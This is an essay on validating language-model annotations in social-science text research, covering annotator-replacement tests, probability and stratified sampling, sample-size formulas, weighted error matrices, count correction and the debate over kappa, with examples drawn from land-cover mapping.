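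The test was good at exposing a badly defined task. On a five-point sentiment scale, the model labelled two passages "mostly negative". When it wrote its own "mostly negative" passages and then labelled them, it chose that label only 5 to 7% of the time. A researcher who saw this would know to use a coarser scale.

The evidence that the test can replace human labels is weaker. Hansen applied it to sentences from financial news that five to eight people had labelled as positive, neutral or negative for investors. She drew 100 sentences on which all the labellers agreed and 100 on which only 50 to 66% of them did, then excluded those that failed the two conditions. The model's labels passed the test for 82% of the first group and 68% of the second, and matched the human labels for 92% and 65% respectively.

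These totals are fairly close, but the test and the human labels often differed on individual sentences. In the first group, the model and all the humans labelled 24 sentences as positive, and the test rejected a third of those labels. The model also labelled five sentences as positive that the humans had all labelled as neutral, and the test accepted three of those labels. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that a label that passes the test is more likely to be correct.

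Hansen acknowledges that the test would miss an error if the model swapped positive and negative both when labelling passages and when writing them, but she considers this very unlikely. A milder version seems easier to imagine, because the same model does the labelling and the writing. If a codebook doesn't count strikes as protests but the model does, the model may label a report of a strike "protest" and also write about strikes when asked for protests, so the test could miss the wrong label. The test also can't check labels such as hate speech if the model refuses to write examples.

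### Do models label better than people?

One sentence in Hansen's study reports that a company has ordered machinery for a new plywood mill. The human labellers unanimously classified it as neutral, but the model classified it as positive. Hansen thinks the model's label may reflect something the labellers missed, since the news could affect the share price. She may be right, but the reconstruction test can't show whether she is.

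An expert's labels would be better evidence. The expert would label the disputed items without knowing which label came from the model, and would also label some undisputed items to find shared errors. An outside record is better still where one exists. For the plywood mill, it could be how the share price moved after the news. In the speed-dating experiment described earlier, it was whether the daters exchanged contact details.

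Recent studies have mostly tested whether a model can take the place of one more coder, which is an easier question. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three coders and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each coder in turn and compares how well that coder and the model agree with the remaining coders. The model passes if, after a small allowance for being cheaper, it beats at least half the coders by a statistically significant margin.

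On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some version of the prompt. But results varied within datasets. For photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, a labeller scores highest on their test by always giving the majority's answer. A model's score therefore falls when it is right and most of the coders are wrong. The test can justify replacing a coder with a model, but it can't show that the model is more accurate than the coders as a group.

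*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that doesn't require the same coders to label every item. It replaces one of three human labels for each item with the model's and measures how agreement changes. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of 10% or more. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. In 49 of the 71, agreement rose, which suggests that the model was a better choice than another person from the same pool. But agreement also rises if the model shares the coders' mistakes, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect such errors.

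One of their datasets, a collection of photographs, came with separate labels that could serve as an outside record. Judged against those labels, the average annotator was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. So some models label simple photographs at least as well as the average annotator, but this doesn't show that they are better than two trained coders and an adjudicator, or that the result holds for harder concepts. On a dataset about persuasion, none of the models passed with the standard prompt.

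### When disagreement is information

These tests assume that coders share a view of the right label and that their differences are mostly noise. A clearer codebook can remove some of that noise, but people also disagree about what is offensive or unsafe, and researchers may want to measure that disagreement. A majority vote would hide it, so they should keep every coder's label, along with the background information needed to compare groups of coders.

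Omar and colleagues tried this with ratings of whether conversations with chatbots were safe. The dataset sorts the raters into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when they drew labels from all the raters together, but only Google's Gemma-3-12B passed when they required a model to pass separately in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. They also propose a stricter version in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much, because it would then hide real differences between people.

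Agreement among all the raters in this dataset was low, with an alpha of 0.20. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.20, because in their simulations a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

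## Which items to check, and how many

Good reference labels are expensive, so most teams can afford them for only a few hundred items out of many thousands. How much a team can learn about the rest from those items depends on how it picked them and how many there are.

### Drawing the sample

The population is all the items a claim is about, such as every news report in a collection. The sampling frame is the list from which the team draws, such as a file with one line per report. An item's inclusion probability is its chance of being sampled. In an example from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), a researcher draws 100 of 10,000 documents at random, so each has an inclusion probability of 0.01.

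The sampling frame may be smaller than the population. Suppose a keyword search cuts 100,000 reports to 20,000 before the model labels any of them. A sample from the 20,000 can show how well the model labelled those reports, but not how many relevant reports the search missed. To estimate that number, the team also has to sample from the 80,000 that the search discarded.

In a probability sample, every item has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Chance decides which of the model's errors end up in the sample, so it may contain too many or too few, but the team can calculate how far its estimate is likely to be from the truth.

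That calculation has no basis if the sample was chosen for convenience. Suppose a model labels 95% of short reports correctly but only 70% of long ones, and the collection contains equal numbers of each. The model's accuracy on the whole collection is 82.5%. Coders who check only short reports, because they are quicker to read, will find an accuracy of about 95%, and checking more short reports will make them more confident in the wrong figure. Picking clear-cut cases causes the same problem. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reports that convenience samples are common in studies that use models as judges, and that researchers don't usually justify the sample size.

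Small departures from the sampling plan can also spoil a random draw. If a coder can't open a report and takes the next one in the file instead, the replacement had a higher chance of selection than the other reports. It is better to record the label as missing and state how many labels are missing. Tyukavina and colleagues similarly warn that discarding map locations because they lie close together can make the inclusion probabilities impossible to work out.

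Coders may find it easier to label every sentence in a few documents than single sentences from many. This is still a probability sample if the team draws the documents at random, but sentences from the same document often have similar errors, so each adds less information. Olofsson and colleagues cite a study of European land cover in which a block 10 km on each side gave no more information than 25 separate random points. Checking 50 sentences from each of 20 interviews usually gives far less information than 1,000 independent checks.

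### When a random draw is impossible

Design-based inference relies on the random draw and requires no assumption about where the language model makes mistakes. Model-based inference instead relies on an assumed statistical model of the errors. For example, a researcher might assume that accuracy depends only on a document's language and length. The researcher could then use labels from a convenient set of documents to predict accuracy for other documents of the same language and length. If accuracy also differs between newspapers, the prediction may be wrong, and its margin of error won't reflect this.

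Model-based inference is defensible when the team can't sample from the population. Egami and colleagues note that their method, which needs known inclusion probabilities, doesn't cover target documents that are unavailable when the experts are labelling. A team that plans to label next year's news has to assume something about how the errors will resemble this year's. It should state that assumption and test it where it can, for instance by predicting the accuracy for a newspaper it left out when fitting the model.

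A team has much less reason to rely on such assumptions when the corpus is already on its computer. It can sample documents with only a random number generator, without the expensive field visits that a random sample of map locations may require. A team that already has some labels can add them to a probability sample, though Tyukavina and colleagues say that this generally improves precision only a little.

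### How many items

Suppose a model's true accuracy is p and the team checks n items drawn at random. The share of correct labels will vary from sample to sample. Its typical distance from p is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of samples, the share falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. If d is the margin of error the team will accept, and z is the number of standard errors, then:

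d = z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

The team has to guess the accuracy p in advance, perhaps from a small pilot. If it expects an accuracy of 85% and wants a 95% interval, it needs 196 items for a margin of 5 percentage points, 544 for 3 points and 4,898 for 1 point. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The right margin depends on how the data will be used. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide before they start what level of agreement their analysis requires. If the analysis needs an accuracy of 80% and the team expects 85%, a margin of 5 points is barely enough. The calculation also applies to each group the team wants to report on separately, so a margin of 5 points for each of ten countries takes 1,960 items in total.

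A very small margin of error is often not worth the money. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which used a language model to classify uses of the verb "consider", suggests aiming for a margin of 1 point. At the paper's example accuracy of 96%, that requires checking about 1,475 items. With that many items, mistakes in the reference labels may well affect the result more than sampling error does, and the money would be better spent on a second coder.

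The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula. An exact calculation multiplies the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the number of items in the corpus, but this factor is close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the corpus. For 50 posts out of 68,000, it is 0.9996.

In one of the papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed, the researchers checked 50 posts, less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Their estimate is imprecise because 50 is a small number, not because it is a small fraction of the posts. Checking 50 random posts from a corpus of 68 million would have given almost the same precision. If 45 of 50 random posts have the right label, the estimated accuracy is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the model could be wrong about one post in five or one in 25. (This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better than the simple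 formula in small samples.)

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't rule out errors in the rest of the data. If a check of 50 items finds none, the 95% interval for the error rate still extends to 4.5%, according to Tyukavina and colleagues, which would be about 3,000 wrong labels in a corpus of 68,000. If a check of 20 items finds none, the interval extends to 10.9%.

Some researchers choose a percentage of the corpus instead. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had language models label harmful social media posts about US elections, and paid people to label a random sample of 1,000 (1.02%). It cites simulations in which about 1% was enough if agreement between coders was high. A sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate an accuracy of 85% to within about 2 points. But 1% of 5,000 posts is only 50, and 1% of ten million is 100,000, which is far more than most studies need.

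### Rare classes

A sample large enough to estimate overall accuracy may contain too few items from a rare class to estimate how well the model identifies that class. Suppose 1% of 100,000 news reports describe an attack on a journalist. A simple random sample of 1,000 reports will contain about ten of them. If the model finds eight of the ten, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%. Coders would have to read a simple random sample of about 10,000 reports to get 100 that describe an attack.

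Stratified sampling can reduce this work. The team divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The simplest way is to group items by the model's own labels. Suppose the model labels 1,000 of 100,000 reports as attacks, is right about 800 of them, and misses 200 attacks among the other 99,000. If the team checked 500 reports from each stratum, it would have 500 with which to estimate precision, compared with about ten in a simple random sample of 1,000.

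The team can use the model's labels to choose the sample that will test them, because the labels affect only how likely each report is to be selected. Within each stratum, the team draws reports at random, so the checked reports represent that stratum even if the model's labels are poor. The team then weights each checked report by the number of reports it represents, which is 1 divided by its inclusion probability. In this example, a checked report represents 2 reports in the first stratum and 198 in the second.

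Without weights, the team would greatly overestimate recall. On average, the sample will contain 400 attacks that the model found and one that it missed, which gives an unweighted recall of 400 / 401, or 99.8%. With weights, the team estimates that the model found 800 attacks and missed 198, so estimated recall is 80%.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) proves a similar result for experiments in which a model scores every essay and people score only some. Researchers can group the essays into strata using anything they know before the human scoring, including the model's scores, without biasing the estimated effect. When researchers use the human scores to correct the model's, stratifying helps most if the model's average error differs between strata, for example if the model scores one group of essays too high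 and another too low.

Stratifying by the model's label still leaves the estimate of recall uncertain. Only about one report in 500 in the second stratum is a missed attack, so more than a third of samples of 500 would contain none, and recall would be estimated at 100%. If a sample contained two, the estimate would be 67%.

Map makers have the same problem with rare changes such as forest loss. They often miss such loss at the edges of the areas where they did detect it, so Tyukavina and colleagues suggest making a narrow strip around those areas a separate stratum. For text, the separate stratum could be reports that the model did not label as attacks but that contain words such as "reporter" and "beaten". Suppose there are 4,000 such reports, and they include 160 of the 200 missed attacks. If the team checks 300 of these and 400 of the remaining 95,000, the standard error of the estimated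 number of missed attacks is about 107. With 700 checks chosen at random from all 99,000, it would be about 168. The separate stratum clearly helps, but the estimate is still rough, and measuring the recall of a rare class still takes many checks.

### Dividing the sample among strata

The best way to divide the checks among strata depends on what the team most wants to know. Checking equal numbers in each stratum helps to estimate precision for rare classes. Proportional allocation, which gives each stratum its share of the corpus, usually works better for estimating overall accuracy and recall. Olofsson and colleagues recommend a compromise that starts from proportional allocation and moves some checks to the rarer classes. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest at least 50 items per stratum, and 75 to 150 if precision is the priority.

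If the team has a single aim, it can calculate the best division, known as Neyman allocation. To estimate how common a class is, the number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is now the number of items in the stratum and p is the share of them that belong to the class. A stratum gets more checks if it is large or if its items are mixed. With 1,000 checks and the two strata in the journalist example, about 83 would go to the reports that the model labelled as attacks and 917 to the others. That would suit a team that wants to count attacks, but would leave few checks for precision.

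The values of p usually come from a pilot, which can be misleading. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a survey of forest loss in Nepal that began with 100 locations in each of six strata. One stratum, with 18% of the area, showed no loss in the pilot, so the formula assigned it no checks. Without the pilot locations, every location in that stratum would have had an inclusion probability of zero. They advise replacing a p of zero with a small positive number.

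Dividing the human ratings poorly between strata makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. Kim gives an example with two strata of 500 items each, where a model predicts human ratings well in one and poorly in the other. The best plan needs 94 human ratings, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. A plan that puts 150 in the first and 45 in the second needs 195 for the same precision. By the same formula, an equal split needs about 101. The best plan therefore saves only about seven ratings over an equal split, while the poor plan needs about twice as many as either.

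Using too many strata can also make an estimate less accurate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 100 human labels had to cover 40 strata, so 30 of the strata received only two labels each. Using half as many score groups gave a more accurate estimate.

### Checking the items the model is least sure of

Many models can output a confidence rating for each label. Checking the low-confidence labels first is a good way to find errors to correct, but a bad way to estimate accuracy. Suppose a model labels 10,000 replies to politicians. Of these labels, 1,000 have low confidence and 60% of them are correct, while 9,000 have high confidence and 95% of them are correct. Overall accuracy is 91.5%, but a team that checks only low-confidence labels will estimate it at about 60%. Even if the team corrects all 400 errors among those labels,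 it will miss the 450 errors among the high-confidence ones.

Recording the confidence threshold does not solve this problem, because replies above it had no chance of being selected. The team also needs to sample some of those replies. If it checks 100 random replies from each group, each checked reply represents 10 replies if it came from the unsure group and 90 if it came from the sure group. With these weights, the estimate will be right on average.

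*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) presents a method that uses the model's confidence to choose which texts people should label, and combines the human labels with the model's. In tests on politeness, stance and bias, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%. It also guarantees valid confidence intervals.

Checking fewer of the items that a model scores with high confidence saves work only if the model is less often wrong about them. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on 19 question-answering systems, for which people had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers. They divided the answers into ten strata by an automatic score and compared ways of choosing 250 human labels. One method gave fewer labels to strata where the scores indicated little uncertainty. Compared with proportional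 allocation, this reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one system.

In that case, the automatic scorer rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certain to be supported by the evidence, but people found support for only 77% of them. The method had cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. The estimate was still unbiased, because every answer had a known chance of selection, but it was much less precise. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. In their tests on three other datasets, ignoring the scores gave a mean squared error 7 to 62% higher than this plan did.

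### Keeping tuning and validation apart

A team can't use the same items both to choose a prompt or model and to measure its accuracy. Suppose a team writes 20 prompts that each give the right label 80% of the time, and tests each on 100 labelled articles. Some will score higher than others by luck, and if the results vary independently, the best score will be about 87% on average, which overstates that prompt's accuracy by about seven points. Prompts tested on the same articles tend to make some of the same errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

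Desai and colleagues found ten tasks in which researchers had refined their prompts against existing labels, nine of them by informal trial and error. Each of those tasks needed a second set of labels for validation.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) studied how researchers use human judges to evaluate long texts written by models. It used a language model to extract details from papers that its human annotators could not cover. The team refined the prompts on 26 papers, tested the final prompts on a separate 125, and reported the model's results only for questions on which accuracy was above 75%.

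That cut-off brings back some of the luck that the separate set was meant to remove. With 125 papers, a measured accuracy of 75% has a 95% interval of about 67% to 82%, so some questions may have passed with a true accuracy below the cut-off. The measured accuracy of questions that only just passed is probably a little too high.

The same thing happens if a team rewrites the prompt after a disappointing validation result. The validation sample has then become a tuning sample, and the new prompt has to be validated on a fresh random sample. The team should budget for this from the start, because if it spends all its money on one set of labels, it will be tempted to use them twice.

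## Measuring accuracy and correcting counts

Once coders have labelled the validation sample, the team can work out how often the model is right and how many items really belong to the class. Take the 100,000 news reports again, 10,000 of which a model labelled as describing a protest. The team draws 300 of those 10,000 at random, and the coders confirm that 255 describe a protest. It also draws 700 of the other 90,000, and the coders find 28 protests that the model missed. (These figures are invented.)

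### From the sample to the whole collection

The team checked 3% of the reports labelled "protest" but only 0.8% of the others, so it has to weight the results. Olofsson and colleagues estimate each cell of the error matrix as a share of the whole population:

share in cell = W × (checked items in that cell / checked items in that stratum)

Here W is the stratum's share of the collection, 0.1 for the reports labelled "protest" and 0.9 for the others. The 28 missed protests are 4% of the 700 checked, and 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, or 3,600 reports in the collection. The same calculation for the other cells gives this matrix:

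| | Reference label: protest | Reference label: no protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated label: protest | 8,500 (255 of 300) | 1,500 (45 of 300) | 10,000 |
| Generated label: no protest | 3,600 (28 of 700) | 86,400 (672 of 700) | 90,000 |
| Total | 12,100 | 87,900 | 100,000 |

The measures follow directly:

- overall accuracy = (8,500 + 86,400) / 100,000 = 94.9%
- precision = 8,500 / 10,000 = 85%
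- recall = 8,500 / 12,100 = 70%

Without the weights, recall would be too high, at 255 / (255 + 28), or 90%. The weights don't affect precision, because it depends on a single stratum.

The matrix also gives an estimate of 12,100 protest reports in the collection. Its standard error combines the uncertainty from both strata:

standard error = √(sum over strata of W² × p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

In each stratum, n is the number of reports checked and p is the share of them that describe a protest. The calculation goes as follows:

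1. For the reports labelled "protest", 0.1² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 299 = 0.0000043.
2. For the others, 0.9² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 699 = 0.0000445.
3. The sum is 0.0000488, and its square root is 0.0070, or about 700 reports.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1,400, so the 95% interval runs from about 10,700 to 13,500.

About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the reports the model did not label as protests. If the team can check more reports and wants a more precise total, it should choose most of them from this group.

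Recall has a wider margin than the other measures because the total number of protests is itself an estimate. If V₁ and V₂ are the results of steps 1 and 2, the formula of Olofsson and colleagues becomes:

standard error of recall = √((1 − recall)² × V₁ + recall² × V₂) / prevalence

This comes to 3.9 percentage points, so the interval for recall runs from about 63% to 78%. The margin is 4 points for precision and 1.4 for overall accuracy.

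The model's labels make the estimate of the total more precise. Checking 1,000 reports drawn at random from the whole collection, without using the labels, would give a standard error of about 1,030 instead of 700. Reducing it to 700 that way would take nearly 2,200 checks.

None of these intervals allows for mistakes by the coders. If they wrongly marked 1% of the non-protests in the larger stratum as protests, the estimated total would rise by about 860, which is more than the standard error.

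### Why counting labels gives the wrong total

The model labelled 10,000 reports as protests, about 17% fewer than the estimated true count of 12,100, even though nearly 95% of its labels were correct. It missed 3,600 real protests and wrongly labelled 1,500 other reports as protests, so its count was 2,100 too low.

Counting the model's labels is equivalent to measuring a forest by counting its pixels on a map. The total includes items the model labeled wrongly and leaves out items it missed. Tyukavina and colleagues reject pixel counting for this reason. They also dislike the name "error-adjusted estimate" for an area estimated from the sample, because it suggests that the estimate was made by correcting the map's total. In the protest example, the 12,100 comes from the coders' labels, and the model's labels only divide the collection into strata.

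Olofsson and colleagues give a similar example, using an invented map of ten million pixels with an overall accuracy of 95%. The map shows 200,000 pixels of deforestation, while the estimate from the sample is 235,086, plus or minus 68,418. The mapped figure lies inside that interval, so the sample doesn't prove it wrong, but without the sample nobody could have known how far off it might be.

The simple label count has no sampling error, while an estimate from a small checked sample can be far from the truth. If the protest team had checked only 100 reports, 30 labelled "protest" and 70 others, the standard error of the estimate would have been about 2,200, roughly the size of the error in the label count. The estimate would then have been no closer to the truth on average, but it would still have come with a valid confidence interval, which more checks would narrow. Running the model on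 more reports would not remove the bias in the label count.

The size of that bias depends on how common the class is. The false-positive rate is the share of items outside the class that nevertheless get its label, here 1,500 / 87,900, or 1.7%. The expected share of items labelled positive is then:

share labelled = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

For the protests, this is 0.70 × 0.121 + 0.017 × 0.879, or 10%. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to hypothetical collections in which protests are rarer or more common. It also includes F1 and kappa, a measure of agreement discussed below.

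| True share of protests | Share labelled "protest" | Error in label count | Overall accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 54% too high | 97.7% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 12.1% | 10.0% | 17% too low | 94.9% | 85% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 22.3% | 26% too low | 89.9% | 95% | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The label count would be right only if protests made up about 5.4% of the collection. The model overcounts protests when their share is lower and undercounts them when it is higher. Overall accuracy is highest in the collection where the label count is furthest off.

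A quick way to see the direction of the bias is to compare precision with recall. The number of protests the model found equals the label count times precision, and it also equals the true count times recall. So:

true count = label count × precision / recall

The label count is right when precision and recall are equal, even if both are poor.

This happened with real data in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which tested language models on labelling hate speech in tweets. One model, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, exactly the true share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two kinds of error happened to cancel at that prevalence. If only 10% of the tweets had been hateful and the error rates had stayed the same, Zephyr would have labelled about 28% as hateful.

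Some teams make the errors cancel by choosing the cut-off for a classifier that gives each item a probability. They pick the cut-off at which the number of labels matches the estimated prevalence. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) compares this method with others. Map makers do the same when they pick the version of a map whose forest area equals the sample estimate. As Tyukavina and colleagues point out, this balances the errors only over the area used for matching. A map with the right total forest area for a continent can still show too much forest in one country and too little in another.

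### Correcting a count with known error rates

The equation for the share labelled positive can also run backwards:

prevalence = (share labelled − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Text researchers call this the adjusted count, and epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the protest reports, it gives (0.100 − 0.017) / (0.702 − 0.017), or 12.1%. This necessarily matches the stratified estimate because both use the same checks.

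The formula is more useful when a team has measured a model's error rates on one set of texts and wants to correct counts from another. *AuAu* (2026), a test of whether language models lean towards authoritarian views, has a model judge the answers and uses this formula to correct for the judge's mistakes. It repeatedly resamples both the human-annotated answers and the test results, so that its margins of error include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Treating those rates as exact would make the margins too narrow.

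The correction depends on accurate error rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), on counting posts that break a platform's rules, warns against taking these rates from a convenient validation set. If the posts that reach the most people are also the hardest to label, rates measured on other posts will give the wrong correction. The paper recommends measuring error rates on a random subsample of the posts used for the estimate, with the same weights. Even then, applying the correction to another year assumes that the error rates have not changed. If they have, the corrected counts can show a false trend.

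Rare classes are the hardest to count accurately, because false positives can outnumber true positives. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reports describe an attack on a journalist, and a model finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will label 1,089 reports as attacks. If the team knows the exact error rates, the formula gives the correct count of 100. But if the team estimates the false-positive rate from its sample as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected count is 212, and at 1.1% it is −12. Measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 38,000 reports.

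*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus, avoided this problem by correcting the count only among reports that a first screening stage had picked out as likely cases. Of those reports, 78% were real cases. If the prevalence had been near one in a thousand, the corrected count would have been meaningless.

If the journalist team can sample from the collection, it can use a simpler method. It can check 300 of the 1,089 flagged reports and directly estimate the number of real attacks among all 1,089, to within about 34. The missed attacks remain hard to count, but the team no longer has to multiply a tiny false-positive rate by 99,900 reports.

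Wide margins of error are normal after a correction. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) labelled 2,977 British police logs for signs of mental ill health and other vulnerabilities, then used human reviews to simulate the likely effect of the model's errors. The corrected counts for the rarer vulnerabilities had wide intervals, partly because the reviewers had checked a limited number of logs. The raw counts were no more certain, even though they had no intervals.

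### The dispute over kappa

Overall accuracy flatters a model when one class dominates. In the early 1980s, map makers adopted Cohen's kappa as a remedy:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as they actually did. In the protest example, the model labelled 10% of reports "protest", compared with 12.1% in the weighted reference labels. Chance agreement is therefore 0.1 × 0.121 + 0.9 × 0.879, or 0.803, and kappa is (0.949 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), or 0.74. A program that labelled every report "no protest" would have an overall accuracy of 87.9% and a kappa of zero.

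That zero is the best argument for kappa. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) calls plain agreement "clearly inadequate" because some of it could be due to chance. Other defenders say that kappa uses the whole error matrix, hardly depends on prevalence, can be calculated for individual classes, comes with a standard error, and has published scales for interpreting it.

In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, Foody rejects all of these arguments. Kappa uses only the correct cells and the row and column totals of a confusion matrix, so two matrices with different patterns of error can have the same kappa. Like kappa, precision and recall can be calculated for single classes and have standard errors. The scales for interpreting kappa are arbitrary, as the creators of the most popular one admitted.

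Kappa also depends heavily on prevalence. Foody gives an example in which overall accuracy and the recall of both classes are about 95%, yet kappa is only 0.59, which is "moderate" on that scale. If the two classes were equally common, the same recall would give a kappa of 0.90. Across all possible matrices with an overall accuracy of 95%, kappa ranges from −0.026 to 0.900.

Foody's main objection is to the correction for chance, because a person using a map wants to know how much of it is wrong, and a label that is right by luck is still right. In 1992, his *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment* proposed replacing kappa's estimate of chance agreement with better ones, which raised the score of one map from 0.60 to about 0.69. He now thinks that an accuracy assessment needs no correction for chance.

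The CEOS protocol, which Foody co-edited, also discourages kappa. Tyukavina and colleagues call the correction unnecessary and add that kappa is redundant because it correlates highly with overall accuracy. The redundancy claim fits poorly with Foody's range of −0.026 to 0.900. Kappa can reveal problems that overall accuracy does not, such as a model missing a rare class completely. But recall shows this more plainly, and it also shows how many items the model missed.

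Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, came to the same conclusion after more than a decade of working with such indices, some of which Pontius had invented. They suggest splitting the total error into quantity disagreement, which is the error in class sizes, and allocation disagreement, which comes from misclassified items whose errors cancel in the totals. For the protest reports, the total error of 5.1% splits into 2.1% quantity and 3.0% allocation. For Zephyr's hate-speech labels, the quantity disagreement is close to zero and the allocation disagreement is about 27%. Quantity disagreement is enough for a reader who only needs a total, but someone who needs to know which tweets are hateful has to look at both.

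### Alpha and F1 in text research

Text researchers still use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and behaves much like kappa. For the protest reports, alpha is 0.74, like kappa. The case against kappa also applies to alpha when a team uses it to measure accuracy against the coders' labels.

Correcting for chance makes more sense when the team compares two coders with each other, because neither coder is the standard and the team wants to know whether the codebook leads people to the same answer. If two coders each label 95% of reports "no protest" without reading them, they will agree on about 90%, and that agreement is not evidence that the codebook is clear. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance and also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. The team should report it with the plain percentage of agreement for each class, since a low alpha may mean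 either that the codebook is vague or that the class is rare and a few disagreements lower alpha sharply.

F1 weights false alarms and misses equally and doesn't show which are more common. The protest model, with 85% precision and 70% recall, has an F1 of 0.77. A model with 70% precision and 85% recall would have the same F1, but its label count would be 21% too high instead of 17% too low. Tyukavina and colleagues accept F1 for comparing maps, provided that precision and recall appear next to it. That seems right for choosing between prompts too, if both errors matter equally to the team.

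Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, warns that the usual measures, including precision, recall and F1, can't fairly compare algorithms unless researchers control both the share of positives in the data and the share each algorithm labels positive. In the table of three collections, for example, the model's precision ranges from 46% to 95% although its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. A published precision of 95% is therefore a poor guide to the same model's precision on a collection where the class is much rarer.

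No single number avoids all of these problems, so the error matrix is the most useful thing a team can publish. Readers who prefer kappa or F1 can calculate it from the matrix. Tyukavina and colleagues want the matrix's cells reported as shares of the population rather than raw sample counts, because readers would otherwise calculate the unweighted recall of 90%. They also require overall accuracy, and precision and recall for each class, with standard errors.

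### Where the 85% pass mark came from

Researchers in satellite mapping have usually treated 85% accuracy as good enough. *A Land Use and Land Cover Classification System* (Anderson, Hardy and colleagues, 1976) lists criteria for a national system that the US Geological Survey was developing. They include at least 85% accuracy in identifying categories such as farmland, forest and water, and roughly equal accuracy for each category.

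They thought 85 to 90% accuracy was satisfactory for planning and management, and about as good as other sources. Follow-up surveys had found, for example, that the 1969 farm census missed 14% of all farms. But they wrote that regulating land use or assessing taxes would usually require higher accuracy, which would cost much more.

*Harshness in image classification accuracy assessment* (Foody, 2008) traces how 85% accuracy became a general standard. The report that the figure comes from mentions it only twice in 28 pages, for a few broad classes on small-scale maps. Later researchers applied it to a global map with 17 classes, detailed maps of forest species and maps of change, often without giving a reason.

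Foody argues that the target is often too hard to reach and that the usual assessment makes maps look worse than they are. That assessment counts every mismatch as a map error, even when the cause is an error in the reference data or a small shift in location. To show how harsh this can be, he added errors to a height model of hills in north Wales, keeping them small enough for the model to still meet an official American standard for topographic maps. He then sorted the heights into 10-metre classes and assessed them as if they were land cover. Only 65.5% of the 1,678 checked locations fell in the right class.

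Many of those errors were between neighbouring height classes, where a difference of a metre can change the label. Similarly, a model rating texts on a five-point scale may choose the point just below a human coder's. For ordered scales, a team should report how far off the labels are as well as how often they match. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no label such as "protest", because every error is equally far off.

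A low score can also be good enough for some purposes. Foody describes a study of how ash and sycamore trees cluster in a mixed wood. The study could miss half of these trees, provided that no more than 5% of those it identified were wrong. Since the wood contained many other species, a map with an overall accuracy of only about 10% could have been enough.

Other uses need a different balance of precision and recall. Tyukavina and colleagues note that officials who send police to stop illegal logging need few false alarms, because each one wastes a trip. A team that uses a map to decide where to look for rare forest loss would rather have false alarms than misses. For text, a historian collecting examples of protest slogans can accept low recall, but a group trying to find every attack on a journalist needs high recall. Someone who only wants a total within 10% of the true count needs recall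 and precision to be close to each other, but both could be well below 85%.

A fixed pass mark for overall accuracy would not reveal any of this. The protest model scores almost ten points above a pass mark of 85%, but a program that never found a protest would also pass, with 87.9%. Foody recommends choosing a target to suit the application before seeing the results, so that the team can't adjust its standard to fit them.

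He thinks map makers have been too lenient because they usually compare the estimated accuracy with the target and ignore the margin of error. A stricter rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the target, in this case 85%. An earlier map of his own scored 89.5%, with a 95% interval that began at 85.5%, so it just passed, but one more error in the sample would have made it fail. The USGS had already used the stricter rule in 1980, when it tested seven land use maps and found that six passed.

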